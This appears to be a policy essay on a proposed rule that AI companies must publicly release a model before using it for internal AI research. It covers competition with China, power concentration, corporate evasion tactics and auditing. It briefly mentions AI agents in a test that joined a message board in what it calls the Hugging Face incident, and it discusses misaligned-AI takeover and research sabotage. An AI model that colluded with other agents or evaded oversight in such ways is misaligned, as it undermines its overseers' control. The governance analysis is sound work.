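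Companies behave as if their research lead is worth protecting. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November assessment to avoid helping other developers. A company that guards even descriptions of its research this carefully would probably make its public models less useful to rivals, as far as the rule allowed.

Closer competition might also make companies less careful. A company with a six-month lead can pause for two months to investigate a strange result, but it may feel it can't if its lead is only two weeks. But a leader has less to fear from pausing if it knows its rivals also have to wait. The net effect probably depends on whether the rule narrows the gap between companies more than it slows them all.

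### Concentration of power

Some people want a careful company to have a long lead. The blogger Scott Alexander, for example, wants to keep available a strategy called "plan C", in which the good companies build powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful companies are about to beat them. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that this amounts to the same plan that openly domineering nationalists have. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys rush to build something dangerous before the bad guys do.

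A release-first rule would largely rule out plan C in its pure form, because the company couldn't develop several generations of its AI in secret. It would lose some of the time that Alexander wants it to spend on safety, but nobody would have to rely on its good intentions.

*Beware delaying public deployment* treats a seizure of power by a few people as a danger similar to a takeover by a misaligned AI. AI takes over in both cases, but in the first it acts for its owners rather than for a goal no human has. Public release makes such a seizure harder because many other people then have AI of similar ability. A government could use it to check the systems it buys for hidden code, a newspaper could analyse a company's accounts, and a rival company could keep its customers.

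If the public model refuses AI research, outsiders can still use it to watch the leading company and defend themselves against it, but not to catch up. This matters little while models improve slowly. It could matter a great deal once AI does most of the research, because the leader could then use its exclusive research tool to build a better model, release that model with the same refusal, and repeat the process. Outsiders would always have the model that the company used to build its next one, but they would depend on the company for each new model.

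Patel's rule would still prevent the leader from going through several generations of models in a few weeks and surprising everyone with the result. The public would have 90 days with each generation before the company could use it to build the next.

The narrow form of the rule, which covers only AI R&D, also does not restrict other uses of an unreleased model. A company could train a model far better than any public one, never release it, and use it to trade shares, influence politicians or break into other people's computers. Other laws forbid some of this, but only the strict form of the rule would forbid using an unreleased model for all of it. People who mainly fear a company seizing power therefore have a better reason to want the strict form than people who mainly fear a misaligned successor.

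Public release makes a company's advantage smaller and easier to see, but a company with enough chips could still be much more powerful than anyone else with the same model. Anthropic, for example, can run far more copies of Claude than any customer can afford, and it decides who may remain a customer.

### Distillation and China

The most common reason for rejecting any rule that slows American AI companies is that they could lose their lead over Chinese ones. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. Brinton thinks the United States could keep its lead under his rule, but the margin may be small. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American lead in AI R&D at only a few months. Lifland's median estimate of the delay from a longer wait is 3.5 to 5 months, which could use up the whole lead if Chinese companies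 continued at full speed.

If the rule slowed American AI companies, Chinese companies might not be able to overtake them. A company with few chips can learn from one with many by distilling its models, but if it depends on this, it can't advance much faster than the company it copies. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would therefore slow Chinese ones too, since they would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

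A release condition weakens this argument. American models would improve more slowly, but Chinese companies would match each one sooner after American researchers started using it. Suppose a Chinese company needs four months after a release to build an equally good model. Anthropic's best internal model was on average about nine weeks ahead of its public one for much of 2026. Without the rule, the Chinese company's researchers would therefore get an equally good model about six months after Anthropic's researchers did. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic's researchers would start using the model three months after its release, and the Chinese company's researchers would have an equally good one a month later.

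Having models refuse to help with AI research wouldn't prevent distillation. A model that won't design a training run will still write software, prove theorems and plan long projects for its customers, and a competitor can train on those answers. Companies can make distillation slower and more expensive by looking for accounts that send suspiciously many requests, but a competitor can spread its requests over many accounts.

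A distilled model may also be worse than the original, and its owner still needs chips to train it and run experiments with it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Four months is therefore probably too short to fully copy a frontier model, at least for companies the size of MiniMax and Zhipu AI.

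Parrack, who works at the research institute Forethought, uses this difference in computing power to argue for slowing down. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. The gain in speed is smaller than the advantage in computing power because researchers can't simply divide a problem among more and more machines. A company with this advantage could give up some of its lead, spend the time on safety and security, and still keep pace with its Chinese rival using only a fraction of its chips.

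A country with more chips can also run more AI workers. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine. If each uses half a unit for research, China has half a unit left for everything else and the United States has eight and a half, or 17 times as much. Even with models no better than China's, the United States could run several AI defenders for every AI attacker.

Parrack adds that slowing down might delay companies less than it seems. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have prevented some of those losses. This argument is speculative, because nobody knows which of those failures came from haste. The argument from chips is stronger, but it depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips out of China. Parrack also considers the possibility that China pools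 its chips in a single project while American companies keep theirs separate. If three American companies each had three of the nine units, each would still have three times as much as all of China, which is a smaller but still comfortable margin.

Parrack's argument concerns a slowdown in research while companies continue to deploy AI, and a release-first rule would fit that description. The argument doesn't depend on keeping models away from Chinese companies. In Parrack's view, the few months' lead is unreliable because China could make up much of it overnight by distilling American models or stealing their weights. If so, the rule would give up part of a lead the United States couldn't count on. The loss would be more serious if American companies secured their weights and learned to prevent distillation, because the lead would then be real and public release would be one of the main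 ways to lose it.

None of this would allow a very long delay. Lifland thinks that making the risks of superintelligence very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far too short for that. He wants the United States to pause AI R&D as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would want American companies to resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

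## How companies could evade the rule, and how it could be enforced

Mowshowitz understands why Patel wants companies to release a model before they use it to build the next one, but he fears that the incentives "would be too perverse". The main danger is probably that a company eager to use a model for research would release it before it was safe.

Under a waiting period with no release condition, a company that spends another month on safeguards loses a month of sales. Under Patel's rule, it also loses research time, because its researchers must wait another month to use the new model. If they work at 80 percent speed without it, another 30 days of safeguard work delays the next model by 30 × 0.2 = 6 days. At 50 percent speed, the delay is 15 days. Companies will therefore be more tempted to rush safeguards as models become more useful for research, and those models will probably also do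 more harm if misused.

Patel predicts that companies will stop releasing their best models partly because preparing a release slows their research. If a law required companies to release a model before using it for research, the same delay would give them a reason to do the safeguard work quickly and badly.

AdamYedidia argues that release is the lower-stakes risk by comparing two uses of the same model, but doesn't address whether the rule might change how much work a company does on the model before releasing it.

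### Releasing a model too early

A law could discourage careless releases by restarting the 90 days whenever a company has to withdraw the model. Suppose a careful company would release its model on day 45 and start using it for AI R&D on day 135. If it released the model on day 20 with weaker safeguards, it could start 25 days sooner, on day 110. But if somebody then found a serious jailbreak and the company couldn't release a repaired version until day 60, its researchers would have to wait until day 150, which is 15 days later than if the company had been careful.

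If the careful release would never go wrong and the company wants only to minimise its expected wait, it would release early unless it thought the chance of a withdrawal was above 62.5 percent (25 ÷ 40). Restarting the clock is therefore a weak deterrent by itself. If the law added another 90 days as a penalty, the threshold would fall to about 19 percent (25 ÷ 130).

A harsh penalty would also discourage companies from withdrawing a public model when they found a fault in it, because they would lose months of research. A regulator could reserve the penalty for companies that hid a fault or ignored their own tests. It would then have to find out what a company knew before the release, which could take a long time.

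The rule could also count a release only after independent testers approve the model's safeguards. This is probably the best protection against a premature release, but the rule would lose some of the clarity that attracted Brinton to it, because somebody would again have to judge whether a model is safe enough. Slow testing would also delay both research and sales.

### Releases in name only

A company could also avoid the danger by releasing a version that hardly anyone can use, or one that refuses even slightly difficult requests. This would limit both the harm outsiders could do with the model and what they could learn from it. Only a rule with a release condition creates this incentive, because a company gains nothing from a nominal release under an ordinary waiting period.

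The table gives some ways a company might do this, with a possible legal answer to each.

| Nominal release | Possible answer | Cost of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model costs 100 times as much as it costs to run | Limit the price to a fixed multiple of running costs | Regulators have to audit those costs, and the company may not recover what it spent on training |
| Each customer gets five requests a day | Require limits at least as generous as for the company's previous model | A larger model may need more chips than the company can spare |
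| A million people are on a waiting list | Start the 90 days only when most applicants have access | The company has a reason to discourage people from applying |
| The model is on sale only in one small country | Require release in the company's main markets | A foreign government can hold up the company's research by blocking the release |

A company could probably invent new obstacles faster than legislators could forbid them, so it might be better to define release by how much people use the model. For example, the law could require 90 days and at least a million tasks from customers who have no connection with the company.

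Requiring a minimum number of customer tasks would also serve the rule's purpose. If customers complete *n* independent tasks without a serious fault, one can be 95 percent confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/*n*. A waiting-list release with 1,000 tasks would rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000, while a million tasks would rule out rates above about 3 in a million. This assumes that customers would notice a fault and that their tasks resemble the ones that matter, so it provides little evidence about sabotage of AI research.

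A useful model with few customers, such as one specialised for chip design, might never reach the required million tasks. Its developer might give free access to people who submit trivial requests, just to reach the total. The law would need a lower threshold for specialised products, and companies would then try to have their models classified as specialised.

### Which model the public must have

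Any rule that sets a waiting period has to define what counts as a new model, or the company might have to restart the wait after every small fix. A rule that requires release also has to specify how closely the public model must match the one the company's researchers use.

The simplest test is whether the public and internal models have identical weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would pass, because they have the same underlying model and Fable's extra classifiers are separate from it. But if a company trained its public model to refuse AI research, as Patel would allow, the refusal would be part of the weights, and the company's own researchers would have to use a model that refuses to do their work. The company could block those requests with a separate classifier instead, but then the rule would discourage refusal training even when a model is safer with both refusal training and a classifier.

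Requiring identical weights would also discourage companies from fixing faults. If a company fixed a minor fault on day 80, the fixed model would count as a new model and need another 90 days. The company might postpone the fix until its researchers had access.

If the law instead counts every later version of a released model as the same model, a company could release an early checkpoint, improve it for two months with reinforcement learning, and immediately use the much stronger result internally. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, says in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains in capability but almost no change in loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A law that used loss to identify new models would miss those gains.

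Comparing capabilities would work better. elifland and romeo describe a version of the waiting period that would let a company use any model no more capable than those it had trained a set number of months earlier. A release-first rule could similarly allow any model no more capable than one the public has used for 90 days. annawang would apply the safety-testing period to a whole model family once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly said its model wasn't covered would face a penalty.

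The law would need to let internal versions exceed the public model by a small margin, to allow for ordinary repairs. A margin of 2 points on Anthropic's capability index would cover the differences that dprkay found between checkpoints of the same training run, and equals about 25 days of progress at the recent pace. Each internal version would always have to be compared with the public model, because if it were compared with the previous internal version, a company could make ten 2-point improvements, 20 points in total, without any of them counting as a new model.

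The company would want its internal model to score badly. Kaplan points out that a company can make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker, and that it can also game broader measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, though with more difficulty. A company might even get a low score without cheating. If it trained a model only for AI research, poor results in medicine and law would pull the model's score below the public model's. Testing research ability separately would help, but the testers would need versions of both models that don't refuse requests, and the judgement a good researcher needs is hard to score.

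Two copies with identical weights can also behave differently if one gets more computing power per request. A company's agents might reason for days while its customers' agents stop after ten minutes. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. A law could forbid companies from doing AI R&D with settings they don't also sell. But few customers would pay for hundreds of agents to work together for a week, so the public would hardly test those settings. The few who did pay might include criminals.

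Outsiders would have trouble checking any of this. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that people outside a company currently can't confirm that the system they are using is the one in a published safety test. Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, contrasts this with operating systems, where publishing a hash for each component is normal. An AI company could file a hash of its weights with an auditor, as annawang suggests. The hash would identify the file, but the auditor would still need access to the company's servers to confirm that customers were using that model and not a cheaper, weaker one.

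An auditor could also give both versions the same tasks and compare their success rates. If the internal version succeeds 75 percent of the time and the public one 73 percent, an ordinary statistical test would need roughly 7,500 tasks for each version to detect the difference reliably. The auditor would need far fewer tasks if the company revealed the probabilities that each version assigns to possible next words, since copies with the same weights and settings should give almost identical probabilities.

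### Where AI R&D begins

Amodei's waiting period has the same difficulty as the narrow form of the release-first rule, since both restrict only AI R&D. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which work a limit on computing power should cover. They want a definition that still slows AI progress when companies relabel their work to evade it, and that reasonable experts would mostly apply the same way.

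Counting everything an AI company does would meet both requirements. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies spend the rest of their computing power on safety and customers. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI development. If their exceptions for narrow safety work and product development proved too hard to judge, they would consider dropping one or both. Dropping both would bring the narrow form of a release-first rule close to the strict form.

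They treat work that needs little computing power as negligible. This principle is sensible for a limit on computing power, but it doesn't transfer well to a release-first rule, because a researcher could get an excellent idea from an unreleased model in a short conversation. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says models already help turn ideas into something that works by suggesting things the human researcher hadn't seen. A release-first rule with an exception for small jobs would allow a lot of this help from unreleased models.

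Companies could also evade the rule by presenting internal use as testing. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up some training code. A company could easily choose the code for its next real training run, call the exercise a test, and keep the faster code. The law could forbid companies to use test results in later models, but researchers can't forget a trick once they have read it. Auditors could require separate teams for testing and development, though that would slow the safety work, and small companies might not have enough staff.

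Lifland and colleagues suggested in August that companies should have to publish all the code and outputs from the computing power they set aside for safety research, with limited exceptions. Auditors then wouldn't need to separate safety research from other research, because a company that used the safety allowance to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors. The same condition could apply to safety work with an unreleased model. The main drawback is that some safety research reveals weaknesses that criminals could exploit, so the exceptions might have to be fairly broad.

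Ordinary programming is harder to police, because a company can't publish all its code. The rule could classify work by the part of the codebase an engineer is changing. An unreleased model could work on the billing system, for example, but not on anything that training runs use. An auditor could check this automatically. The company would have to keep product code separate from research code, and engineers would sometimes have to use an older model to fix a storage system that both share.

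A company might also evade the rule by passing an unreleased model's work to a released one. The unreleased model could write a detailed research plan for the released model to carry out, or the company could train a small model on the unreleased model's outputs, then release and use the small model. The rule would therefore have to cover the unreleased model's outputs as well as its direct use, as SB 27 does.

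### Checking what runs on the chips

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that enforcing even a limit on internal deployment requires a verified account of all of a company's computing power. Checking a list of approved models isn't enough, because the company could follow the rule on every chip the inspector sees and break it on the others.

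The auditors would first check that the computing they can see is doing what the company says, and then look for computing they can't see. They would have to distinguish internal jobs from customers' jobs, confirm that no internal job is running a restricted model, and make sure that research done with public models doesn't get back into the company. Lifland says he has medium confidence in the argument and may have missed something important. But the need to look for hidden computing is hard to dispute, because a hidden copy of a model doesn't show up in the records of other machines.

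Larsen and Dean propose a log of everything a company runs. Each entry would record who started the job, how long it ran and which chips it used. For research jobs, the company would also record the code and data, any agents the job started, and any agent that started it. For jobs that run a finished model, it would record which model and whether the outputs feed into training. It would also keep transcripts, except those of customers whose contracts forbid this.

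An auditor could check Brinton's rule fairly easily by searching the log for research jobs that used a model missing from the public list. Patel's rule is harder to check during the 90 days, since the company is already running the model for millions of customers. An employee or contractor could open a customer account and do AI R&D through it, and the log would show this as ordinary customer use. SB 27 has the same weakness, because it lets companies sell a model during the waiting period. A rule that kept the model switched off for everyone except testers wouldn't have this problem.

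Larsen and Dean would publish a summary about every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company says are not AI R&D. An auditor would choose the projects at random, in proportion to the computing power they use. Suppose 2 percent of the computing power in that category really goes to disguised AI R&D. The chance that one summary includes at least one disguised project is

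1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45 percent.

Over six summaries, which cover about 90 days, the chance rises to 97 percent. But if the disguised work uses only 0.1 percent, the chance over the same period is about 16 percent. Somebody would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description. Random samples are therefore good at catching large violations but would probably miss a few valuable conversations with a forbidden model.

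Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under much more pressure to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. This is an estimate for a system that doesn't exist yet, and they say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

An error of 6 percent would matter more for a release-first rule than for a limit on computing power. If the figure means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, a company limited to 15 percent for AI R&D might actually use 21 percent, which is still a severe restriction. But under a release-first rule, a company could devote the whole 6 percent to running a forbidden model. With a million chips, it would have 60,000 for secretly running AI researchers.

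A company's reports could be wrong even if its chief executive doesn't lie. Managers might gradually classify more research as product work, or a team might hide its work from the company's leaders. Larsen and Dean want companies to report through channels that carry penalties for false statements, such as financial disclosures, partly because executives would then investigate their own staff more carefully.

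### Evaluators and whistleblowers

Public testers see only the model a company decides to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Enforcement has the same limitation, because customers can't tell whether researchers used a checkpoint months before its release. Evaluators working inside the company might see them do it.

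Frontier companies committed in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research. A law could require these evaluators to report violations to the government. The companies would probably become more guarded with them, since their reports could lead to fines.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify what the companies claim. A release-first rule would require less trust in one respect, because anyone can check whether a model is on sale. But to check what a company does with models that aren't on sale, the government would depend on much the same records and inspections as under SB 53.

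Employees may be the best protection against a large secret programme. Lifland and colleagues note that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in the summer asking for ways to pace AI development, so many of the people who could notice a violation might be willing to report it. Violations are easiest to notice under the strict form, since an employee who sees an unreleased model answering emails knows that the company is breaking the rule. Under the narrow form, the employee has to know what the model's work is for. A company could reduce the risk of exposure by giving the model to only a few loyal researchers, but that would also limit how much it gained.

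A law could entitle whistleblowers to a share of any fine and protect them from dismissal and lawsuits. It would have to let them show the regulator confidential records, some of which would be valuable to competitors or foreign spies. The risk of a leak is manageable if the regulator has good security.

### Penalties and emergencies

The penalties in SB 27, for example, may be too weak. Lifland and colleagues report that a court could order a company to stop and fine it for each day of a violation. The maximum daily fine is $1 million or an unspecified percentage of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The bill has no criminal penalties. If the percentage were very low, 90 days of secret use might cost $90 million. That is less than 9 percent of what even the smallest company covered by the bill spends each year on frontier AI R&D, and some companies would gladly pay it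 for a three-month lead.

Independent verification of companies' reports on their computing power would also come too late, starting 18 months after the bill's limits take effect. The regulator would have no power to audit until then. A release-first rule with the same timetable would depend mostly on companies' honesty and whistleblowers at a time when AI may already do all of the research, according to the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

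Taking away the benefit of a violation might deter companies better than a fine. If a company used an unreleased model to build its successor, the law could bar the successor from AI R&D for a year. This would work well if auditors discovered the violation early. If they discovered it several model generations later, nearly everything the company had would contain some code or data from the forbidden model, and a court would have to choose between a nominal penalty and shutting down most of the company's research.

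Any limit on internal use also needs an exception for emergencies. In annawang's example, a harmful model is already causing damage, and its developer has just trained a patched model that could counter it. An auditor could permit the developer to use the patched model before releasing it, and a standards body or the legislature would later confirm or revoke that permission. The narrow form of the rule, which restricts only internal use for AI R&D, would rarely need the exception, since defending a network isn't AI R&D. It might need it if the company had to use the unreleased model to train the patch.

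The emergency exception should probably be limited to a particular incident, as annawang proposes. Otherwise, a company could claim that falling behind China was an emergency, and an official might find that hard to refuse. Separately, if the government banned a model's release, the company would be unable to meet the release condition however safe its research was.

### Work moved to other companies and countries

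Two companies could get around Patel's rule by using each other's models. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI release new models on the same day and neither model refuses AI research. Anthropic's researchers could spend the 90 days using OpenAI's model while OpenAI's researchers used Claude, and neither company would be using its own model too early. Lifland says auditors would have to check for the use of rivals' models. A ban on using any new model for AI R&D, whoever made it, would prevent this, but it would also cover university researchers and thousands of small companies.

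Startups create a similar problem, as they would under SB 27. Legislators could forbid a frontier company from buying research that a startup did with the frontier company's new model, but the startup's founders might take jobs at the frontier company instead. Requiring public release makes this more likely than an ordinary waiting period does, because every model that might be useful for research would eventually be available to startups before the company could use it internally.

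A company could also move the forbidden work to a data centre abroad. The United States could require any company that sells AI there to follow the rule everywhere and to admit auditors to its foreign data centres. American companies would then gain little by moving, but other governments might refuse to let the auditors in. The requirement also wouldn't affect a Chinese company that had no American customers.

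An international agreement could cover such companies, but each country would want evidence that the others were complying. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, reports that the technical tools to provide it aren't ready. He writes as a non-expert about a treaty to pause training. If countries signed one today, he thinks they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Those methods could show whether a data centre was running, but enforcing a release-first rule would require a way to tell which model a running data centre was using and what for.
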